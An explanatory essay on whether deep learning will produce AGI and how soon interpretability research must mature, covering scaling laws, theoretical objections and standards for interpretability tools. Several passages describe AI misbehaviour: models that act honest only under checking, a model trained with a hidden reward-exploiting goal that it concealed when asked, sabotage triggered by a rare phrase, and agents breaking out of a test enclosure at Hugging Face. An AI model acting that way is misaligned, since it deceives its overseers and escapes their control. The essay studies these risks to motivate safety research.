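# Is Deep Learning the Path to AGI, and How Soon Must Interpretability Mature?

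## Deep learning, AGI, interpretability and the argument that links them

Deep learning is a way of making software by training it on examples instead of writing out its rules. The result is a neural network, a very large array of simple arithmetic units arranged in many layers. These networks run today's chatbots, coding agents and image generators. Many researchers expect the same method to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. The people who train these networks cannot explain in any detail how they work inside. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from what happens within it. If deep learning produces AGI soon, that research may have only a few years to become dependable.

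### What training produces

A neural network takes in numbers and puts out numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Large models have many billions of weights. At the start of training the weights are random, so the output is noise.

Take a large language model, a network whose first task is to predict text. During training it receives the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for each word that might come next. The error, or loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that really came next. A *p* of 0.2 makes a loss of 1.61, a *p* of 0.5 makes 0.69, and certainty makes zero. The training program then works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and moves the weight the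 other way:

new weight = old weight − η × slope of the loss

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions, reason and act, largely through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, such as a correct answer or code that passes its tests. All of this training scores results, so any set of weights that produces good results will do, and nobody chooses which one training produces.

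Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Developers can read every weight, and no neuroscientist can do the equivalent with a brain, but a list of billions of numbers does not by itself explain how the model works.

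Training can produce methods that no engineer designed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One path through the network computed the rough size of the answer, another computed the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrongly described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network trained on clock-style addition, which had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves. Researchers understood that method only in retrospect.

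Some interpretability researchers build models simple enough to understand from the start, and others try to identify which parts of an input led to a particular decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations a network has learned. They break the network into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and test those hypotheses. They hope to find features, which are patterns of activity that each stand for one concept, and circuits, which are connected sets of parts that carry out an identifiable computation. Anthropic's researchers traced one such circuit by asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active as the model worked out the answer, Austin. When the researchers swapped in the features for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that it was using the intermediate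 step of identifying the state.

Single neurons are poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. To undo the overlap, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the first network's activity into many features, with only a few active at once. Other researchers start with a concept and look for it using a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to detect one property. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

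Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as having knowledge that can be used to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal such as better control. This definition covers anything from complete prediction to a single useful repair. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the field also lacks a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

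### What counts as AGI

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term "AGI" in 1997, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory now called Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Definitions since then differ greatly in how much a system must be able to do to count as AGI.

Some definitions of AGI are economic. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defines it as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Researchers often survey experts about machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, while some forecasting models use a measurable effect on the whole economy.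 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists both of these criteria and adopts one close to that used in the surveys.

Other definitions compare AI systems with human cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of that year, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties but compare a system with a sample of adults, which distinguishes beating the median person on all ten from the much stronger result of reaching the 99th percentile on all ten. Legg distinguishes minimal AGI, which can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from full AGI, which also covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories. He expects three to six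 years between them, as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes and agrees with a demanding definition from Google DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis requires every human cognitive capability, including the ability to invent something like general relativity, as well as physical skill.

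Two people can therefore agree about the technology and still disagree by years about when AGI arrives. In September 2026, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Legg thought the announcements were premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

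Interpretability is needed once a system can do serious harm and hide what it is doing. A system may reach that point without being able to invent general relativity, so the most demanding definitions of AGI are probably the wrong ones for judging how soon interpretability must mature.

### Two forms of the premise

Definitions of AGI based on ability don't specify how to build it, and Burnell and colleagues say that theirs prescribes no modelling approach. The deep learning premise is the further claim that the first AGI will come mainly from deep learning. It has two forms. In the narrow form, scaling up today's training recipe with bigger models, more data and more computing power is enough. Its supporters rely on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as those quantities grow. In the broad form, deep learning plus some new ideas is enough.

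Critics of language models often reject them as the path to AGI without rejecting deep learning. Yann LeCun is the best-known example. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, notes that he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning. He has called language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, according to Storyboard18's *Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about AI is wrong* (2026). By June he had softened that view. In Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he allows that better language models could be one path, though a slow one, and calls for "new paradigms". His own company is building "world models", which predict the consequences of actions. But his preferred design, V-JEPA, is also a deep network. It forms its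 internal representations by learning from video, and its builders do not choose what it learns any more than a chatbot's builders do. If LeCun is right about language models, researchers will still have to solve the interpretability problem for another kind of network, and less of today's work may carry over.

Hassabis is an example of someone who accepts the broad form. In October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, though that April he had listed continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the problems still to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. If solving those problems requires new ideas, the narrow form is false, but his forecast could still be right.

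### The argument, step by step

The case for hurrying interpretability research needs only the broad form. It runs as follows.

1. The first AGI will come mainly from deep learning.
2. It may come soon.
3. Behaviour alone cannot show that such a system is safe.
4. Interpretability can supply the missing evidence.
5. Interpretability is not yet ready to supply it.
6. Interpretability must therefore mature quickly.

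Evidence on the claim about deep learning includes theory about what networks can represent and learn, measured trends such as scaling laws, the performance of finished systems, and expert opinion. The claim about timing relies mostly on trends and forecasts. Theory hardly helps there, since a proof that some network could do a task doesn't show when anyone will train it.

The claim about behaviour is partly a matter of logic. Suppose one model answers honestly because training made it honest, and another because it has learned that honest answers earn reward when someone is checking. The two give the same answers to every question that someone checks. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that an AGI trained like today's most capable models could end up like the second model, and would look well-behaved. Experiments are needed to show whether real models do this.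 Ordinary testing also has a simpler weakness. Benchmark results alone do not reliably predict a model's real-world usefulness or risk, which the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, calls an "evaluation gap".

Fortune (2025) reports that some experts object that human minds are opaque too, yet we rely on people every day. This objection has some force against demands for complete transparency. But we trust people because we have long experience of creatures built like ourselves, and the addition example suggests that little of that experience transfers to AI. LeCun raises a different objection. He told Forlini that recent incidents, including the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came from badly designed test enclosures and were "totally preventable". If so, better containment would remove much of the risk,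 though it would help less with a system that its owners have let out of the enclosure to act on their behalf.

Researchers can test whether interpretability can fill the gap by planting a flaw in a model and having other researchers look for it. Reviews of the field also assess its readiness. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) finds that current research is limited to toy models or small fragments of larger networks, and that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), published eight months later, still treats scaling up to the most capable models as the central open question.

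The conclusion does not quite follow from the five claims above unless we also assume that extra effort would make interpretability mature sooner, and that no other safety work would give the same assurance earlier. Both assumptions are open to dispute, and a person who rejects either one could accept all five claims and still put the money elsewhere.

### Christiano's case for not waiting

The first part of the argument goes back to a November 2016 essay by Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback. He asked readers to consider "prosaic AGI", a system that can replicate human behaviour and is built without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. This is close to the narrow form, although today's kind of language model did not yet exist. He worried that reinforcement learning could make such a system pursue an easily calculated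 reward, and that nobody knew how to make it pursue what people want. He imagined an automated organisation, trained to maximise profit, that might outcompete human firms by selling cheaper goods and by using manipulation and extortion.

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%. He did not claim it was likely, but he thought that chance was enough to justify working on it, partly for two reasons related to timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment work (work on making AI pursue human aims) might matter ten times more if powerful AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later, and prosaic AGI was also most probable if powerful AI arrived early. Under his guess, even a one in ten chance of early arrival would account for more than half the expected value of an hour's work, because it would contribute 10 × 0.1 = 1.0, against 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 from all later dates together.

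Christiano also argued against waiting until the design of AGI is known. Suppose each possible design needs entirely different safety work, and the most likely design has probability *p*. Work on that design today will be useful with probability *p*, so knowing the design in advance would make the work at most 1/*p* times as effective on average, or four times if *p* is a quarter. An individual researcher who chooses the wrong design may find that none of their work is useful. Still, a fourfold gain is a weak reason to do nothing for a decade. If AGI needs a new idea, Christiano expected it to share many techniques with prosaic AGI, so his case also applies to the broad form.

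Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it was probably impossible to align a prosaic AGI. Christiano replied that such impossibility claims are very hard to establish, and that solid evidence for one would be valuable because it would show that people had to coordinate on another way of developing AI. The essay argues for alignment research in general and does not single out interpretability, so the claims about behaviour and about looking inside need their own support.

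### Three standards of maturity

How soon interpretability must mature depends on what it has to be able to do. The lowest standard is useful evidence, meaning that a finding from inside the model, combined with whatever else investigators know, changes what they believe or do. Anthropic reports an example in which its researchers studied a version of Claude trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit the biases of the automated scorers that developers use in training. The model tended not to disclose the goal when asked, but the researchers found features for the goal inside the model. This is useful evidence, though it concerns one planted goal in one model. Anthropic also said in 2025 that its circuit-tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort.

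Reliable diagnosis is a stricter standard, requiring tools that find most of the serious problems in a model nobody has examined before, with known rates of misses and false alarms, as a hospital scan does. One test would be to give a team fifty models, some with planted flaws, without saying which. The tools would meet the standard if the team found nearly all the flaws, rarely flagged a sound model, and had similar success with flaws nobody planted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set roughly this standard as a goal in a 2025 essay.

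The highest standard for interpretability is a near-guarantee that nothing dangerous is hidden. A model might behave well on every input except one rare phrase that triggers sabotage. To rule that out, researchers would have to account for practically everything the network can do, including on inputs nobody has tried, because any unexplained part could contain the trigger.

A hypothetical example shows how much these standards differ. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and the tools never raise a false alarm. If they detect half of the flaws, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 5%. If they detect nine in ten, it falls to about 1%, which might be low enough to release a chatbot but too high to let a model run a power grid. Lowering it to about one in 90,000 would require tools that miss only one flaw in 10,000. These calculations assume that the tools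 miss flaws at random. That assumption would fail for a model that had learned to hide its aims, which is the case where people most want a guarantee.

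## Arguments from theory for and against deep learning as the route

The case for hurrying interpretability assumes that AGI will come mainly from deep learning. People argued over that premise long before any system was good enough to test it, so much of the debate concerns what a network could compute in principle and what training could find. These arguments show what each side has to assume, and help separate objections to the narrow form of the premise (today's recipe) from objections to the broad form (deep learning in general).

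### More computation and larger networks

The best-known argument for deep learning comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the task. In chess, a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, while most researchers were trying to encode how good players think. Go followed about 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. Speech recognition and computer vision followed the same pattern. In each field, Sutton writes, built-in knowledge helped for a while, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning on a larger scale.

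Sutton's argument rests on the falling cost of computation, so it assumes that the cost will keep falling. It also assumes that four fields with clear measures of success are a fair guide to intelligence in general. The argument supports search and learning broadly, and deep learning is only one kind of learning. Learning played little part in the 1997 chess program, and the statistical methods that first won in speech recognition were not neural networks. Someone in 2005 could have accepted the whole argument and still bet on a method other than deep learning. The winning systems also kept some human knowledge. For example, the vision networks that Sutton mentions apply the same small filter at every point of an image, which builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears.

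*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, turns the lesson into a prediction about neural networks. Gwern wrote it in response to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. Under the strong version of the hypothesis, which is the narrow form of the premise, researchers who have an architecture that scales can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. The weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind at the time, is close to the broad form. It holds that researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, though each piece will scale.

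Gwern's explanation of why predicting text should lead to intelligence is easiest to follow with loss measured in bits (−log₂ *p* rather than −ln *p*). A model that guesses at random among 256 possible characters has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is lowers the loss to about 5, and at about 2 the model's sentences start to make sense. People score roughly 0.7. The last small reductions in loss reflect large improvements in content. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream," choosing at random between "he" and "she" adds only one bit over 73 characters, or 0.014 bits per character. Forgetting that someone in a story has died adds even less. To remove all such errors, a model would have to keep track of who is alive, what freezers do and what people want. Memorising also becomes inefficient at some point. A table works well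 for a few thousand sums, but a procedure for addition eventually takes less room and predicts better.

Gwern had doubts about this reasoning. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but training might never reach that loss. It might require more text than exists or an impossibly large network, or the model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. The argument therefore depends on how fast the loss falls in practice and on what a model can do at each level of loss.

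Supporters of deep learning also point to the brain, a large network of fairly simple units whose connections change with experience. The brain is generally intelligent, so networks of that broad kind can be. Gwern adds that the human brain looks much like a scaled-up primate brain, which suggests that size explains much of human intelligence. This argument supports deep learning only if artificial units capture what matters in neurons, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights to reduce error) can do what the brain's learning does, and evolution contributed nothing essential that developers can't supply. But a newborn's brain does not start from random weights, and some researchers, such as Steven Byrnes, expect AGI to use brain-like learning algorithms very different from a language model's.

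### What a network can represent and what training can reach

A mathematical result from around 1990, the universal approximation theorem, seems to settle whether a suitable network exists. Take any continuous function *f* on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance ε above zero. Then some network with a single hidden layer,

g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N),

stays within ε of *f* everywhere in the region. Here σ is the fixed function that each of the *N* units applies, and almost any choice except a polynomial will do. The other letters are weights. In one dimension the idea is easy to picture. A unit with a steep σ acts as a step, two opposite steps make a block, and enough narrow blocks trace any curve. If thinking amounts to a function from what a person perceives and remembers to what they do next, then some network comes close to it.

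But the theorem puts no practical limit on *N*. With ten blocks along each input dimension, a function of 100 inputs needs 10¹⁰⁰ blocks, more than any computer could hold. Deeper networks can be much smaller if the function has the right structure, but nobody knows whether human thought does. The theorem also gives no method for finding the weights.

The 2021 post *Transparency and AGI safety* explains why the missing method matters. Training follows a single downhill path, determined by the starting weights, the data and some randomness, rather than searching every network of a given size. The network we want may not be on any path that ordinary choices of starting weights and data lead to.

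The starting weights may have to be special. A video lecture course contains enough information for some networks to learn the subject, since students' brains learn it that way. But networks that resemble brains closely enough may be very rare among large networks, and researchers might have to borrow from neuroscience to find a starting point near one. The training data may have to be special too. Perhaps a model can learn from contest mathematics questions only if it has already mastered arithmetic. Planning and efficient learning might also require lessons in an order that nobody yet knows, which the post calls the "hard paths hypothesis". If so, forecasts that consider only computing power will give dates that are too early.

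This threatens the narrow form, because getting from today's recipe to AGI could require an unknown number of discoveries about starting points and training sequences. The broad form allows for such discoveries. The post shows only that the theorem gives no reason to think good paths are common, not that they are rare.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts well-known objections to language models by the kind of limit they assert. A surprising number of critics who appear to claim that a network could never represent a certain ability are in fact claiming that it couldn't learn the ability from a feasible amount of data.

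### Generalising beyond the training data

Gary Marcus has objected since the 1990s to how neural networks learn. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he discusses a small network trained to copy binary numbers. All its training examples are even, so the last digit is always 0. Given the odd number 1111, the network outputs 1110. A person who saw the same examples would probably guess that the rule is "copy" and answer 1111.

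The network failed because each output unit has its own weights, and training never gave the unit for the last digit a reason to output 1. What the other units learned about copying could not carry over to it. Connecting each input to the matching output would give a network that copies every number, but training on these examples does not produce one. Marcus concludes that such networks lack rules over variables, like "for any *x*, output *x*", and that AI needs symbolic machinery alongside the networks.

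One reply is to change the network. If it uses the same weights for every digit, it can learn to copy odd numbers after training only on even ones. Researchers call such a built-in tendency towards certain solutions an inductive bias. Another reply is to broaden the training data until little falls outside it, though this helps least with new science, where nobody has the examples. The addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is mixed evidence, since the model did more than look up an answer but had not learned the general procedure of carrying digits.

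If the problem persists however much data developers add, the narrow form fails. Marcus's objection could also defeat the broad form, but only if the symbolic part does most of the reasoning. A language model that calls a calculator is still mainly a product of deep learning, but a system whose network only recognises objects, while hand-written logic does the reasoning, would not be.

### Compounding errors and world models

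Yann LeCun has a more mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on those already written. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposes that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has an error rate of 0.1% per step, its chance of getting 1,000 steps right in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 5,000 steps, the chance is 0.7%. LeCun wrote that only a major redesign could fix this, and in September 2025 he was still calling such models "doomed", according to PPC Land.

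The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that it assumes the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error can be corrected. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption.

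The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are permanent. Suppose instead that a checker, such as a program's tests, immediately catches a share *c* of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and that the system retries each rejected step until it passes. The error rate among accepted steps then falls from *e* to e(1 − c)/(1 − ec), which is close to e(1 − c) when *e* is small.

Suppose instead that the system can repair earlier mistakes, so that at each step an answer that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability *r*. If *p* is the chance that the answer is on track now, the chance one step later is (1 − e)p + r(1 − p). As the answer gets longer, this chance settles at r/(e + r), which is 99% when *e* is 0.1% and *r* is 10%.

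| What happens to a wrong step (error rate 0.1%) | Chance of success after 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| It stays wrong | 37% | 0.005% |
| A checker catches 90% of errors at once | 90% | 37% |
| A checker catches 99% of errors at once | 99% | 90% |
| Each later step has a 10% chance of repairing it | 99% | 99% |

A checker that catches 99% of errors lets the system work about a hundred times longer at the same chance of success, but that chance still falls exponentially with task length. If the system can repair errors later, the decline stops. This calculation counts only the final state, however, so it applies to a proof or program that the system can revise before anyone relies on it, not to an email already sent. Both calculations assume that the system's checks are sound, but a system that has misunderstood the task may check its work with the same misunderstanding.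 Miranda proposes measuring how success falls with task length and seeing whether a model with permanent errors or one with recovery fits better. That is the right test, because the formula can't show which one describes a real system.

In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun acknowledges that some systems now generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. He says these are no longer pure language models and calls their search very primitive. So the formula applies to a model that writes straight through without checking. Today's recipe already includes reinforcement learning on code that has to pass tests, which rewards a model for finding its own mistakes. The compounding argument only slightly weakens even the narrow form, and it does not weaken the broad form.

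LeCun's case for world models is stronger. A system that can predict the results of its actions can try out plans before it acts. To get from an office in New York to Paris, it would first plan the main steps, such as reaching the airport and taking a flight, and then the smaller ones, such as going down to the street and finding a taxi. LeCun thinks that language models mostly lack this ability and that text alone won't provide it.

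LeCun argues that the obvious remedy, training the same kind of model on video, works badly. A model can assign a probability to each word in a finite vocabulary, but nobody knows how to represent a useful distribution over all possible next frames, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains one network to turn each input into an abstract summary and another to predict the next summary from the present one. The training has to prevent the first network from giving every input the same summary, which would make prediction trivially easy.

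The approximation theorem implies that a large enough network can represent a world model. Guerzhoy observes that LeCun's argument therefore depends on whether a model can learn one from text. Gwern's reasoning suggests that it can, because a model predicts stories about freezers better if it has learned what freezers do. LeCun replies that a child's eyes send the brain about 50 times as much data in the first four years as the text used to train a large language model at the time. He counts about 16,000 waking hours and two million optic nerve fibres carrying about ten bytes a second each, which makes 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes. The comparison is suggestive but crude, because much of what the eye sends is repetitive, and people blind from birth develop ordinary general intelligence with far less data.

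If LeCun is right, the narrow form is false, but the broad form could still be true, since JEPA is also deep learning. He expects machines to match people in every domain eventually. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports him saying in April 2026 that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path. He also wants such systems to be safe by design, with fixed "guardrail" objectives that rule out harmful plans. But a learned world model would have to predict which plans cause harm, and if it failed to predict the harm from a plan, the guardrail would let that plan through.

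### Learning from experience and learning efficiently

By 2025 Sutton had become a critic of language models. In an interview that September with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to imitate what people say, whereas an intelligent agent should learn from what happens after it acts. Predicting the next word is different from predicting how the world will respond. A model that only imitates has no goal of its own for judging whether a result is good or bad, and its weights do not change with experience after release. This view is consistent with his earlier essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, which he ended by asking for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Training on human text can look like another way of building human discoveries into the machine.

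Developers can answer that reinforcement learning now rewards models for results, and that a model can use what it reads during a task. But Sutton's point about fixed weights still holds for any model whose developers stop training it before release. Continuing to train models after release may require new ideas. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues found that ordinary deep networks gradually lose the ability to learn when trained on a long series of tasks. Resetting a small fraction of little-used units preserved that ability.

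Sutton's objection counts only against the narrow form of the claim, because a network that keeps learning by reinforcement still uses deep learning. Such a network would be harder to interpret, however. Researchers who examined it before its release would know only what it was like then, so they would have to keep examining it as it learned.

François Chollet, a deep learning engineer, objects to judging progress by skill at particular tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Roughly, a system gets more credit for harder generalisation and less for relying on more built-in knowledge and experience. If two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same strength at chess, one after 1,000 games and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. With enough training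 data, a developer can make a system skilled at any known task, so a high score may be weak evidence of how the system would handle a task that nobody prepared it for. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how systems handle such unfamiliar tasks.

On this view, scaling might keep increasing a model's skill without making it more intelligent. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues in reply that GPT-3 learned new tasks from a handful of examples, so larger scale had made learning itself more efficient. The two sides disagree about what counts as the model's experience. If it includes the training text, the model is very inefficient, since LeCun estimates that a person would need 170,000 years to read that text. But if training plays the role that evolution played for humans, only the examples in the prompt count, and the model appears to learn quickly.

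The definition of AGI also matters here. An inefficient learner trained on nearly every occupation could meet OpenAI's economic definition, but it would not meet Hassabis's, which requires the ability to invent something like general relativity. Chollet's objection counts against the narrow form mainly if AGI must handle real novelty. He favours combining deep learning with a search over programs, so his objection counts against the broad form only if the search provides most of the system's ability.

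### The intractability proof

All these critics leave room for some better way of building intelligence. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to prove that no machine learning method, present or future, can produce human-like intelligence from human data in a realistic amount of time. A sound proof would seriously threaten both forms.

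They imagine an engineer who can draw perfect examples from a distribution *D* of situations paired with human behaviour. The engineer must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, that has a reasonable chance of satisfying

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here *s* is a situation that takes *n* bits to describe, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The requirement on *A* is very weak. If people might do any of 3 out of 100 possible things, a random choice is human-like 3% of the time, and *A* only has to beat 3% by a margin that does not shrink too fast as situations become more complex.

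The proof works by contradiction and uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples and must decide whether some small, efficient program predicts them perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 Hirahara proved this problem intractable, meaning the time it takes grows out of all proportion as the problem gets larger. Such results rest on standard but unproven assumptions in computer science. Suppose the engineer had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the answer would be "perfect", and otherwise "chance". This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no such learning method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially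 many situations however impressive it looks.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof does not match the informal argument. The informal argument takes *D* to be the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows *D* to be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, make legal moves. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew, but it does not settle whether one can learn the distribution of human behaviour.

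To illustrate this, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The proof needs no other changes, yet deep networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The same argument would also "prove" that no method can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

A defender of the proof might answer that people with pen and paper can carry out almost any algorithm, so human behaviour must include the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps, and that without them the task becomes artificial, like predicting coded messages without the secret key. The reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the proof.

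The reply succeeds, and the proof as it stands undermines neither form. A repaired proof would also have to account for the difference between human-like behaviour and AGI. A system rewarded for correct mathematical proofs or working code can become very good at producing both without behaving like a person, and most definitions of AGI require that a system can do the work, not that it resembles a person.

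In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or the usual assumptions about hard problems are wrong. But evolution took billions of years and did not learn from human data, so its success is little evidence that AGI can be built quickly. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that AGI is learnable, and expects that if anyone ever builds a human-level language system, the demonstration will come before any formal proof that such a system is possible.

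## What measurements of scaling show

Gwern's argument left two questions for researchers to answer by measurement: how fast a model's loss falls as training grows, and what a model can do at each level of loss. They can now answer the first fairly precisely. The second is much harder, and it causes most of the disagreement about what the trends imply for AGI.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed training budget between a bigger model and more text. They trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights) and fitted one formula to the final losses:

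L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

*L* is the average loss per token, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on limited text. *A* and *B* set the size of these two terms, and *a* and *b* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so doubling both *N* and *D* quadruples the computation.

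In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times larger, and beat it on a wide range of tasks.

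Their published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. One of the original researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected law is

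L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, the second term is 0.0815 and the third is 0.0752, which gives a loss of 1.974. Multiplying both *N* and *D* by ten takes 100 times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.886.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.886 | 0.069 |
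| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.848 | 0.030 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 4.4%, which raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token from 13.9% to 15.2%. These small gains multiply over a long text, so the larger model would give a real passage of 1,000 tokens a probability about 10³⁸ times higher than the smaller model would.

All three rows lie beyond the sizes used in the fit. The standard error of *E* is 0.03, as large as the remaining gap in the last row, so the law cannot show how close such a model would be to the floor. Developers have also moved away from Chinchilla's ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss only for a given training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may train a smaller model for much longer because it will be cheaper to run.

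### Why a falling loss does not predict abilities

As Gwern's ice cream example showed, a particular ability may barely affect the average loss. Many abilities also require several steps to go right, so LeCun's compounding formula applies. On 20-step tasks that one mistake ruins, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds on 12% of tasks, and at 99% on 82%. Steady improvement in the steps can therefore make an ability seem to appear suddenly, and someone watching only the loss would not know when to expect it.

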